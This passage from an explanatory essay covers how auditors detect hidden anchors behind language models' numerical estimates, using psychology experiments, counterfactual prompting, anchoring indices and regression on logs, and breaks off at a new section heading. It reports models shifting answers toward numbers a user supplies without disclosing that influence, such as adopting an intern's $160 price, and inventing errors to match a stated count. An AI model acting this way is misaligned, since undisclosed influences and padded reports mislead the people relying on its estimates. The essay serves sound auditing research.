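# Finding the hidden reference points behind a language model's numerical estimates

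## Anchors, reference points and how a language model produces a number

When a language model gives a price, score, probability or quantity as its own judgment, that number is an estimate, and it can depend on other numbers the model has read. Suppose a user pastes in the description of a house, asks what it is worth, and gets $450,000. A second user pastes in the same description, adds that a neighbour thinks the house would sell for about $600,000, and gets $520,000. Both answers come with similar paragraphs on floor area, the school district and recent sales nearby, and the second answer never mentions the neighbour's figure.

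That house is invented, but people do use models this way. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) reports that LLMs' house price estimates approach the accuracy of conventional machine-learning models, but that their price ranges are overconfident. For a real case similar to the house example, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to set the launch price of a premium cotton T-shirt. In one conversation it recommended $48, as a competitive price for premium basics. The next message asked whether it was sure and mentioned that an intern had suggested $160. The model changed its answer to exactly $160. It now placed the shirt in the luxury tier, citing the cotton, the organic certification and a gross margin of 92.5%, and did not mention the intern. Only 12.6%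 of conversations adopted the $160 after one challenge, but someone who saw only the final answer in this one would have had no reason to suspect that the intern's number had played a part.

A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including instructions, documents, user messages and earlier turns. A reference point is a number or level in the context that an estimate depends on, and it is hidden if the model's explanation of the estimate doesn't mention it. To call a reference point hidden, an auditor has to show that the estimate depends on the number itself, rather than on something that came with it (such as the fact that a colleague disagreed), and that the explanation omits the number. Calling the influence undue takes a further argument, because a neighbour's guess may be informative.

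### Anchoring in people

Psychologists have studied this kind of dependence in people for half a century and call it anchoring. An anchor is a number that an experimenter supplies to see whether estimates move toward it. In the founding experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. The experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, as Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink this 20-point gap.

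The wheel was a good choice because its number carried no information about the United Nations. Anchors outside the laboratory are rarely so uninformative. Kazak and colleagues asked 170 Polish property professionals to value an apartment from a short description whose last sentence gave a proposed price, either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty. The average valuations were 195,882 and 267,508 złoty, a difference equal to 46% of the distance between the anchors (a ratio known as the anchoring index). Experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. But a proposed price is also weak market information, so some of that movement could be reasonable. The same doubt applies to some of the older studies, since a few later experiments that made the randomness obvious, with a die roll or a spreadsheet's random-number button, did not find the effect.

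Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move toward a value they find acceptable, and stop too early. The anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. High school students given five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those given the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320, and both groups seem to have extrapolated from the first few multiplications.

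Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), pointed out a gap in this account. If people adjust only until they reach the edge of the range they find plausible, they should have nothing to adjust when the anchor is already inside that range. Yet an earlier experiment had found anchoring on believable prices, between $65,900 and $83,900 for a house listed at $74,900. They proposed selective accessibility as an alternative. To decide whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it might be 3,000 miles long and recalls facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the person estimates the length.

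They tested this by asking 32 students whether, for example, the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (25 metres for others), and then asking for either its height or its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the high-anchor group's answers averaged 1.75 standard deviations above the low-anchor group's. When the dimension changed, the gap fell to 0.24. If the number alone had caused the gap, changing the dimension should not have mattered. The sample is tiny, but an auditor of models can borrow the design directly because it separates the effect of a number from the effect of the question's content. Both adjustment and accessibility may operate. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* cites work suggesting that adjustment matters more for anchors people generate themselves and accessibility more for anchors others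 supply.

Experimenters have used the same procedures on language models almost unchanged. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used two formats. In the two-step format, they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. In the one-step format, they put an irrelevant sentence ("The slot machine stopped on 114") before a question about the weight of a pelican. The psychological explanations are harder to apply to models. Huang and colleagues treat selective accessibility as at best a partial analogy. An auditor can still establish that an estimate depends on a number without settling whether anything in the model resembles adjustment or recall.

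### From a prompt to a number

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. Some models split numbers into single digits and others into groups of up to three, so "450,000" may be seven tokens or three. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

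p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum is over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Suppose the first digit of a house price can be either 4, with a score of 2, or 5, with a score of 1, ignoring all other tokens. At temperature 1, the model writes 4 in 73% of runs and 5 in 27%. At temperature 0.5, the split is 88 to 12, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model writes 4 almost every time. Hosted models can still vary a little at a setting of zero because of rounding differences in parallel computation. The probability of a whole number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before. If a model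 writes digit by digit, a slight change in the scores for the first digit can therefore move a valuation by $100,000.

The same prompt can yield widely different numbers. Cohen and Hage-Youssef gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one T-shirt prompt 1,000 times, without a suggested price. Its recommendations averaged $63.71, with a standard deviation of $4.72. The $48 answer that preceded the intern's suggestion was unusually low, nearly $16 below that average. The difference between two single answers to this prompt has a standard deviation of about $6.70, which is larger than the average shift produced by any of the study's eight suggested prices when the suggestion came before the model's first answer. Comparing one answer given with a figure to one given without it, as in the story of the two house buyers, therefore shows very little about the figure's effect. Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected 300 answers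 for each combination of price and source, which reduces the standard error of each average to roughly 27 cents if the spread stays the same. Huang and colleagues collected 100 per condition.

The scores come from a network called a transformer. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open model whose internals Huang and colleagues examined, has 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, giving some positions more weight than others. The feed-forward block then transforms the information at each position separately. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so if the neighbour's $600,000 affects a price that the model writes fifty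 words later, attention heads must have carried something about it forward, perhaps in several steps.

Models also differ in how they are trained. A base model has learned only to continue text, so given a house description, it may produce another listing. To make an instruction-tuned model that responds to requests, developers train the base model further on example conversations and on judgments of its answers. A reasoning model is also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps become part of the context for the final number.

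*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 estimates the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt named a threshold of 40 million and promised a donation to a good cause if the estimate did not exceed it. The summary of the model's reasoning passes through 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million and ends at 36 million. The final figure might depend on the threshold, the promised donation or the model's own earlier figures, and one transcript is not enough to separate their effects.

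### Where the numbers come from

Documents and instructions contain the most potential reference points. The T-shirt brief included a unit cost of $12, a target margin of 50 to 60% and three bands of competitors' prices, and a competent recommendation should depend on all of these. A house description has a floor area, a year of construction, a street number and perhaps an old sale price. Even a street number can affect an estimate. Kazak and colleagues mention an 1875 survey of Istanbul in which door numbers influenced the appraisals.

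Users state fewer figures, but those figures come with social information. "An intern suggested $160" gives a price, the source's standing and a hint that the user might like agreement. Any of these could move the answer.

The third source is earlier turns, which can include numbers the model itself produced. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) reproduces a simulated apartment negotiation in which the seller opens at $2,850, the buyer offers $1,530, and the seller counters with $2,750. When the seller makes that counteroffer, its context contains both its own opening price and the buyer's offer, so the $2,750 could depend on either. The multiplication experiment is the nearest human parallel.

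### What an auditor can see

How well an auditor can investigate these numbers depends on access to the model. An auditor who can only exchange text with the model, through a chat window or a commercial interface, can rerun a prompt with one feature changed and compare the answers, which researchers call counterfactual prompting. With many past prompts and answers, the auditor can also use behavioral regression, which means fitting a statistical model that predicts the estimates from features of the context. The auditor can then check whether the model's explanation mentions the numbers found by those two methods. Even the text may be incomplete, since Betley and colleagues had to work mostly from summaries of closed models' reasoning. They could read the raw reasoning of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

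Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. For short answers, researchers can then read the distribution directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of samples. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses these probabilities to compute a weighted average answer. For GPT-2, a small early model, the average was 39.7 with an anchor of 10 and 44.6 with an anchor of 65, although the prediction intervals overlap heavily.

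Probabilities also show influence that doesn't change the text. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a model had to pick an integer from 1 to 30. On one prompt, an edit to the model's internal values cut the margin in favour of 17 from 10.93 to 10.57 nats, a unit of log-probability. The odds fell from roughly 56,000 to 1 to 39,000 to 1, and the model still answered 17. On another prompt, the edit left the margin close to zero, and making the edit 5% stronger changed the answer from 17 to 15. An auditor who saw only the text would have recorded no effect on the first prompt and a clear effect on the second.

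Token probabilities can miss an anchor's effect on a reasoning model. The model's working may have nearly determined the final figure by the time the model writes it, so the final probabilities can strongly favour that figure even if an anchor influenced the working.

An auditor with the model's weights, its learned parameters, has the fullest access and can run the model privately, record its activations and overwrite them. Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another, for instance from a run with a high anchor into one with a low anchor, to find out which values change the answer. Repeating this over many components can help isolate a circuit, a small set of components or connections that reproduces most of the behavior. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares the circuits for low and high anchors across several model families. An auditor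 with the weights can also plant a known reference point in a model through training, then check whether the other methods find it. Developers of closed models don't release their weights, so outside auditors do this work on open-weight models and usually cannot check whether a circuit found in one of those has a counterpart in a closed model.

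## What it means for an estimate to depend on a number, and how the pull is measured

The claim that a house valuation depends on the neighbour's $600,000 can mean any of three things, and different audit methods provide evidence for different ones.

Estimates depend on a number statistically if they vary with it across recorded prompts. For example, a bank might have logged 5,000 valuations in which the customer also passed on somebody's guess, and the valuations might tend to be higher when the guesses are higher. An estimate depends on a number counterfactually if changing only that number in the context would change the distribution from which the model samples its answer. The dependence is mechanistic if an auditor can change the answer by overwriting an internal state that carries the number.

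The bank's correlation could exist without any counterfactual dependence. Large houses attract both high guesses and high valuations, so a model that ignored the guesses would produce the same pattern. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) gives a real case in which logs alone would not show whether a model was relying on a number in its prompt. Yang asked six models to list the errors in 123 four-sentence passages from learners' essays, and some prompts gave an error count for the passage. When that count was correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported almost exactly that many errors, which it could have done either by counting well or by copying the number. When Yang overstated the count by two, it over-reported by 1.98 on average, so it must mostly have been copying.

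An estimate can also depend on a number counterfactually but not statistically. For example, the bank's standing instructions might include, on every call, the statement that a typical home in the region sells for $400,000. Because the figure never varies, no analysis of the logs can connect it to the valuations, even though changing it to $500,000 might move all of them.

The mechanistic sense is harder to classify. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Something similar could happen when a reasoning model reads that an intern suggested $160, writes that an intern's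 guess deserves no weight, and recommends the price it would have recommended anyway. Deleting the intern's sentence would then leave the price unchanged, but overwriting the internal state that led to the dismissal might change it a great deal.

Every counterfactual effect has a mechanism, because the text can influence the answer only through the model's computation. But the internal state responsible for the effect might encode only that the user mentioned some figure, or that somebody disagrees, rather than the number's value. An auditor who tests internal components one at a time can also miss the mechanism.

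### When two copies of a number hide each other

Mueller, following the philosopher David Lewis, treats counterfactual dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary. In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, which philosophers call overdetermination. If only one child had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

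An auditor who deletes one number at a time can miss the influence of a figure that appears twice. Suppose the neighbour's $600,000 appears in the user's message and again in an email pasted below it, and the model's valuations centre on $520,000. If the auditor deletes the figure from only the message or only the email, the valuations still centre on $520,000. They fall to $450,000 only when the auditor deletes both copies.

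Deleting every copy of a value together, including paraphrases such as "six hundred thousand" or "$150,000 more than yours", solves this problem when the auditor knows which items are copies. But two different figures can also be redundant, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten numbers in a prompt have 1,024 subsets, each of which needs many samples. Mueller suggests testing insertion as well as removal for internal components, and the same approach applies to text. Adding a single copy to a prompt that contains neither would move the valuation to $520,000 and reveal its influence. An auditor needs both tests because insertion can miss numbers that matter only in combination. If a floor area and a price per square metre work this way, inserting one alone does nothing, while removing either from a prompt that contains both has a large effect.

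A related case is preemption, where one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her rock breaks it, but stopping her would not have saved the bottle because Billy's rock would have hit it. Similarly, a model might use the user's figure when there is one and fall back on the listing price when there isn't. The auditor then has to remove the user's figure before retesting the listing price.

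It isn't clear how often any of this happens. Researchers have documented preemption inside language models, where some attention heads take over when an experimenter disables others. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. He added that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. If copies of a number in a prompt also behave that way, an auditor who deletes only one copy will underestimate the number's influence but still detect it.

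### The auditor's argument

An auditor who accuses a model of leaning unduly on a hidden reference point needs four premises:

1. The estimate changes with the number by more than repeated sampling of one prompt would produce.
2. The number itself is responsible, and not something that came with it.
3. The model does not disclose that it used the number.
4. The number gave the model no good reason to move.

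Premises 1 to 3 make the number a hidden reference point, and premise 4 makes its influence undue.

The T-shirt conversation appears to support premise 3, because the explanation never mentioned the intern, but one conversation can't establish premise 1. Premise 2 remains open because the intern's figure came with a question about whether the model was sure. For premise 4, the auditor would have to argue that an intern's suggestion carries little information about the right price, which seems plausible but doesn't follow from the transcript.

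Premise 2 is the easiest to take for granted. Yang's prompts claimed that a text had an exact number of errors and told the model to find them. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported a single valid correction when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt claimed six errors, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones: four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks and an unnecessary article before "depression". The number clearly changed the answer, but a person told to find exactly six errors might also pad the list out of obedience. Yang says that the experiment does not separate anchoring from following instructions or imitating the prompt. A test of premise 2 would have to put the number in a sentence that neither asserts nor requests anything about the quantity being estimated.

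One approach to premise 4 is to vary how much trust a number deserves while keeping its value fixed. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) presents the same figures once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as coming from a reliable reference source. A model whose estimate shifts equally in both cases is ignoring the source. The difference between the two shifts measures sensitivity to the source, not accuracy, because every anchor in the experiment is wrong by a factor of 1.5 and a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore both versions.

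### Measuring the pull

The usual measure comes from psychology. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, described a procedure that begins with a calibration group, whose members estimate the quantities without any anchor. The experimenters then choose anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and give them to other participants. The anchoring index uses the resulting medians:

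AI = (median under high anchor − median under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the two anchors led to the same median, and an index of 1 means the medians are as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means the higher anchor led to the lower estimates.

One question in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* has a true answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. If the median estimate were 24 days under the low anchor and 33 under the high one (these results are invented), the index would be (33 − 24) / (49 − 15) = 9/34, or about 0.26.

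A second version uses logarithms:

AI(log) = [ln(high estimate) − ln(low estimate)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

For the same medians this gives 0.318 / 1.184 = 0.27. The two versions agree here because the numbers are close together, but they diverge for quantities that people would compare by ratio, such as the number of trees in a forest. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and estimates of 30 and 300, the ordinary index is 0.27 and the logarithmic index is 0.5, meaning that the estimates moved half of the way in ratio terms. The logarithmic version is probably the better choice when plausible answers span several orders of magnitude. Jhang computes the logarithmic index separately for each question and then averages the results. Each anchor is the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, so the denominator is nearly the same for every question.

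Jacowitz and Kahneman also convert anchored estimates into percentiles of the calibration group's answers, which lets researchers pool questions about days, metres and dollars. For a language model, repeated answers to the prompt without an anchor can stand in for the calibration group. The method works less well for a model than for people, because one model's answers often vary much less than a crowd's. If the T-shirt recommendations follow a bell curve, their 15th and 85th percentiles are about $59 and $69, so the anchors are only $10 apart. A suggestion of $160 is 20 standard deviations above the average, and any sizeable move toward it puts the estimate beyond the 99th percentile.

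When the same person or model answers before and after it sees a number, researchers often use the weight on advice instead:

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In the T-shirt conversation, the weight is (160 − 48) / (160 − 48) = 1, or complete adoption of the advice. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial answer. If the intern had suggested $50, an ordinary difference of $6.70 between two answers would have produced a weight above 3 or below −3. The measure also counts a return to the average as influence. The initial $48 was so low that a fresh answer ignoring the intern would have been near $64 on average, giving a weight of 0.14. An auditor can correct for this return to the average by asking for a second answer in matched conversations that contain no advice.

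Medians of sampled answers are unnecessary if the auditor can read the model's probabilities. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* offers the model nine candidate answers, which include the truth and both anchors, and reads the probability of each one. It compares every anchored prompt with a matched control, in which a string of X's of the same token length replaces the number. The low and high anchors get separate controls because they may differ in length. The expected value is the average of the candidate answers, each weighted by its probability q, and the measure is how far that average moves, as a share of the range of candidates:

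EV shift = [Σ v·q(v | anchor) − Σ v·q(v | control)] / (largest v − smallest v)

Total variation distance adds up the changes in probability without regard to where they occur:

TVD = ½ Σ |q(v | anchor) − q(v | control)|

Suppose that for the 27-day question the control prompt puts 80% on 27 and 20% on 33, while the high-anchor prompt puts 50% on 27, 30% on 33 and 20% on 49. The expected value rises by 5 days, from 28.2 to 33.2, which gives a shift of 5/34, or about 0.15. The total variation distance is 0.3, since 30% of the probability has moved to a different answer.

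Total variation distance and the shift in expected value can rank models differently. Under high anchors, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had a larger total variation distance than the base version (0.160 against 0.097) but a smaller expected-value shift (0.023 against 0.042). The tuned model's answers changed more but moved less consistently toward the anchor. Its expected value rose on 65 of 100 questions, compared with 87 for the base model. An auditor can use total variation distance to measure whether a number changes the model's answers, but needs the signed shift to tell whether the answers move toward that number.

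The measured pull also depends on the choice of candidate answers. With nine options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved down under low anchors and up under high ones on 66% of questions. With two options, it did so on only 2%, and its average shift under a high anchor was −0.421, a large movement in the wrong direction. An auditor who offered only two options could have concluded that this model's answers move away from anchors.

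### Presence and dose

The anchoring index compares two prompts that both contain a number, so it can't show the effect of including a number at all. In the 27-day example, the index is 0.26 regardless of the median without an anchor. If that median is 28, the anchor of 15 lowered the estimate by 4 days and the anchor of 49 raised it by 5, as one would expect from a pull toward each. If the median is 20, both anchors raised the estimate, even though 15 is below 20.

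The first story is nearly pure dose response, in which the estimate rises as the number rises. The second contains a presence effect too, a shift that occurs whatever the number's value. If the response is roughly a straight line, an auditor can separate them:

estimate = b + p + w·(x − b)

Here b is the median under a matched control, x is the number in the prompt, and w is the dose response. The presence effect, p, is the shift that would remain if x equalled the answer the model would have given anyway. With two anchors, w equals the anchoring index. The value of p is −0.6 days when b is 28 and +5.3 days when b is 20. A straight line always fits two anchors, so checking whether the response is linear takes at least three.

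Yang's experiment can show both effects in real models because it includes three stated counts and a condition with no stated count. Changing the stated count from two too low to two too high raised the reported number of errors by 3.28 to 3.74 for the four GPT and Claude models, or 82 to 94% of the four-error difference. For the two Gemini models, the rise was only 0.14 and 0.21. GPT-5.4 reported 1.3 too few errors when the stated count was too low, 0.1 too many when it was correct and 2.0 too many when it was too high, so its response is steep and not quite linear.

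Without a stated count, however, GPT-5.4 over-reported by 7.3, so the inflated count reduced its reports by more than five errors. Little of this reduction is a presence effect. The passages contained about five errors on average and the model was reporting about twelve, so a stated count of seven was above the true count but below the model's own answer. Experimenters who set anchors around the true value, as Yang and Jhang both do, can end up with a "high" anchor that lowers estimates. Jacowitz and Kahneman avoid this problem by using a calibration group to set anchors around what respondents would have answered without them.

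Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a different pattern. It under-reported by 2.15 errors without a count, by 2.40 when the stated count was two too high, and by 2.61 when it was two too low. The difference between the two false counts is small but in the expected direction. However, the model reported fewer errors with the inflated count than with no count, even though the inflated count was well above what it had been reporting. A pull toward the number can't explain that drop of 0.25. The drop just misses Yang's threshold for statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.057), and the prompts differed in wording as well as in the number, so it is only a hint of a presence effect.

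### How the measures mislead

Yang also gives a sensitivity index, which is the absolute difference between the reports with and without a stated count, divided by the true count. With the inflated count, GPT-5.4's index is 1.23, the highest of the six models. Because the index uses the absolute difference, it doesn't show that GPT-5.4's reports went down.

It is safer to report both the signed mean and the absolute index, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the signed mean. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 the true count changed its average bias only from 0.16 to −0.02, but the absolute index was 0.30, a strong effect. The stated count lowered reports that were too high and raised those that were too low, and the two shifts nearly cancelled in the average.

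However, an absolute measure is above zero on average even if the number in the prompt has no effect, because answers to the same prompt vary. If the answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average absolute difference between two of them is about 1.13σ. For the T-shirt prompt without an anchor, that is $5.33, or 8% of the average price.

The two measures that Huang and colleagues use differ sharply in this respect. Their A-Index, for questions that first ask whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, is the absolute value of the anchoring index:

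A-Index = |(median under high anchor − median under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)|

The average uses the absolute value of each question's A-Index because some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions, and negative values would have reduced the average intensity across the dataset. As a result, a model with an index of 0.5 on half the questions and −0.5 on the other half would average 0.5, the same as a model with an index of 0.5 on every question. Noise raises the average only slightly, because the absolute value is taken after the 100 answers under each anchor have been reduced to a median. If answers to the 27-day question had a standard deviation of 8 days and the anchors had no effect, the absolute A-Index would average about 0.03.

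For irrelevant numbers, such as the slot machine's 114 before a question about a pelican, they use a different formula:

R-Error = mean of |(answer with anchor − answer without anchor) / answer without anchor|

The R-Error averages the absolute difference between the answers in each pair, so random variation alone keeps it above zero, however many pairs are collected. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of about 18% of their mean, the R-Error reaches 0.2 without any influence from the anchor, and 0.2 is the cut-off that Huang and colleagues use for counting a question as anchored. They discard the highest and lowest 15% of answers, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The formula also leaves out the anchor's value, so it can't distinguish a move toward the anchor from a move away from it. One of their questions asks how many billion trees grow in the Amazon (390) after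 mentioning 939 socks in a drawer. A model that moved from 390 down to 300 would score the same as one that moved up to 480, although only the second moved toward 939.

Huang and colleagues also require a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05), which helps avoid counting pure noise as anchoring but doesn't stop noise from inflating a small effect. With 100 pairs and answers that vary by 20% of their mean, a true shift of 6% would be about enough for significance, and ordinary variation would push the R-Error above 0.2. Trimming may also weaken the test. If it was done before the t-test, the remaining answers would look less variable than the answers really are. For normally distributed answers, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would then flag roughly 21% of comparisons between identical prompts. For the higher-or-lower questions, also requiring an A-Index above 0.4 probably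 screens out most such cases, but the R-Error's cut-off screens out fewer because of its floor.

The remedy is to compare the no-anchor condition with itself. An auditor collects, say, 200 answers to the control prompt, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and computes the study's measure, such as R-Error, as though one group had seen an anchor. Repeating the split a thousand times shows the range of values the measure takes by chance. Huang and colleagues describe no such comparison, so it is hard to know how much of a given R-Error reflects the anchor. Total variation distance needs the same check whenever the auditor estimates probabilities from samples. With nine equally likely answers and 100 samples on each side, two runs of the same prompt differ by about 0.16 on average. The tuned Llama model showed the same distance under high anchors, but that result contains no sampling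 noise because the researchers read the model's probabilities directly.

A value near zero can also be misleading. Jhang found small average indices for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on random-number anchors. But a preliminary screen showed that gpt-6.1-sol already knew the answers to too many of the questions for a fair test, and an anchor is less likely to shift an estimate when the model already knows the answer. The index also depended on the form of the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average index of about 0.95 when it gave one estimate and 0.34 when it gave five weighted estimates that Jhang then averaged. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, the same change raised the index from 0.04 to 0.20.

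*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a measure of anchoring can depend on the experimental set-up. Vaccaro crossed nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, and calculated an anchoring index for each of the 2,430 combinations. A researcher might defend any of these set-ups, but the results range from clearly negative to above 1.0, while Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could thus pick three models from different companies, report that all of them anchor as people do, and leave out the combinations that give other results. Averaging over more questions would narrow the spread, and some of it is noise from anchors that are close together, because the index divides by the distance between them. Still, an auditor can learn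 little about a different model or prompt from a single published index. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register their models, prompts, exclusion rules and main measure before they collect data, and disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried first.

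## Regression on the model's recorded estimates

An auditor who can't rerun a model may still be able to get its records. Suppose the bank hands over its 5,000 logged valuations. The auditor extracts the final estimate from each answer, then codes the features of the context that might have influenced it: the customer's figure, the last number before the answer, the model's previous estimate if the conversation contained one, and facts such as floor area and year of construction. If some customers gave no figure, a separate yes-or-no column has to mark them, because a zero in the figure's own column would mean that the customer thought the house was worthless. The next step is to fit an equation such as

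estimate = a + w₁·(customer's figure) + w₂·(last number) + w₃·(previous estimate) + b·(floor area) + … + error

Least squares, the standard method, picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. A w₁ of 0.2 means that, among conversations that match on every other coded feature, valuations are on average $20,000 higher when the customer's figure is $100,000 higher. The auditor then checks the equation on logs not used in the fitting. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the estimates that the equation accounts for. If R² is low, the weights describe only a small part of what the model was doing.

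### Policy capturing

The method comes from the study of human judges. As *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) recounts, judgment researchers since Kenneth Hammond in 1955 have described a judge by a policy that links the features of a case to the judgment. Policy capturing estimates the weights in that policy from repeated judgments. It builds on Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge can't observe a quality directly and has to infer it from cues, as an appraiser infers a house's market value from its roof and kitchen. Whether a cue is informative is a separate question from whether it affects the judgment. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies this distinction to language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

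A standard equation relates a judge's accuracy to two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the truth and the other predicting the judgments:

r = G·Rt·Rj + C·√(1 − Rt²)·√(1 − Rj²)

Here r is the correlation between judgments and truth. Rt measures how well the cues predict the truth, and Rj measures how well they predict the judgments. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. C, the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions, is useful to an auditor.

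Simple weighted sums describe human judges rather well. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research in which interactions between cues usually explained little of the variation. The best argument for using regression on language models is that it needs only text, uses the prompts people actually send, and can rank many candidate features at once. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights for 87 attributes to the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers. Testing those attributes one at a time, with 100 answers to each changed prompt, would take 8,700 runs for a single case. In the fitted weights, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Under good conditions, fitted weights can also be close to the true ones. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and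 colleagues trained two models to use randomly chosen weights, and regression on the models' choices gave weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87.

### When the figure and the estimate share a cause

Logs are rarely such good conditions, because the customer's guess and the model's valuation both depend on the house. To see how far this can distort a weight, let x be the value that the model infers from the description alone, scaled to have a variance of 1. The customer's figure is u = x + noise, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The model's estimate is

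y = 0.8x + 0.2u

The auditor can't observe x and regresses y on u alone. The slope is the covariance of y and u divided by the variance of u:

slope = (0.8·1 + 0.2·1.25) / 1.25 = 1.05 / 1.25 = 0.84

The true weight is 0.2. The other 0.64 arises because x rises by 0.8 on average when u rises by 1, and the estimate moves by 0.8 for each unit of x. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the model ignored the customer and answered y = x, the slope would still be 0.80. Collecting more logs would make the 0.84 more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

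Adding floor area, age and district to the regression helps only as far as they capture x. Suppose together they predict x about as well as the customer does, with an independent error variance of 0.25. The weight on the customer's figure then falls from 0.84 to 0.56. With an error variance of 0.05, it is still 0.33. The part of x they miss might come from a phrase in the model's input, such as "needs some updating", that the auditor didn't code.

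If the bank later learns what the houses sold for, C gives a partial check. Suppose the sale price equals x. Regressing the price on u leaves x − 0.8u unexplained, and regressing the estimate on u leaves 0.8x − 0.64u, which is 0.8 times as much, so C is 1. Real prices are noisier, which lowers C, but a clearly positive value is a warning that the estimates follow something about the houses that the auditor left out. A value near zero doesn't rule out an omission, because a glossy brochure could raise customers' guesses and the model's valuations without affecting sale prices.

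Measuring x perfectly would remove the bias, but the correlation between x and u would still make the customer's weight less precise. Since x accounts for 80% of the variation in u, the weight's standard error is 1/√(1 − 0.8), or 2.2, times what it would be if the two were unrelated. The auditor needs five times as many logs for the same precision. Or suppose that the customer's figure is also the last number in the prompt in 95% of the 5,000 logs. The auditor can then use only the other 250 to tell which of the two descriptions matters. Some regressions penalize large weights, and their rankings can depend on the penalty. Ridge regression tends to split the weight between nearly identical variables, while the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, sometimes almost arbitrarily.

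Researchers often use the first estimate to compute the weight on advice, which is the change in the estimate divided by the gap between the advice and the first estimate. *Human aversion?* (2025) computes this weight for a language model that combines predictions from people and machine-learning systems. An auditor with many conversations might avoid dividing by small gaps by regressing the change on the gap. But the first estimate is subtracted in both, so its random variation creates a positive slope. Suppose a model ignores the advice and draws a fresh T-shirt price each time, with the standard deviation of $4.72 that Cohen and Hage-Youssef measured, and the suggested prices have a standard deviation of $10. The slope is 4.72² / (10² + 4.72²), or 0.18. Entering the first estimate and the advice as separate predictors brings the advice's weight back to zero on average.

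### Randomizing the features

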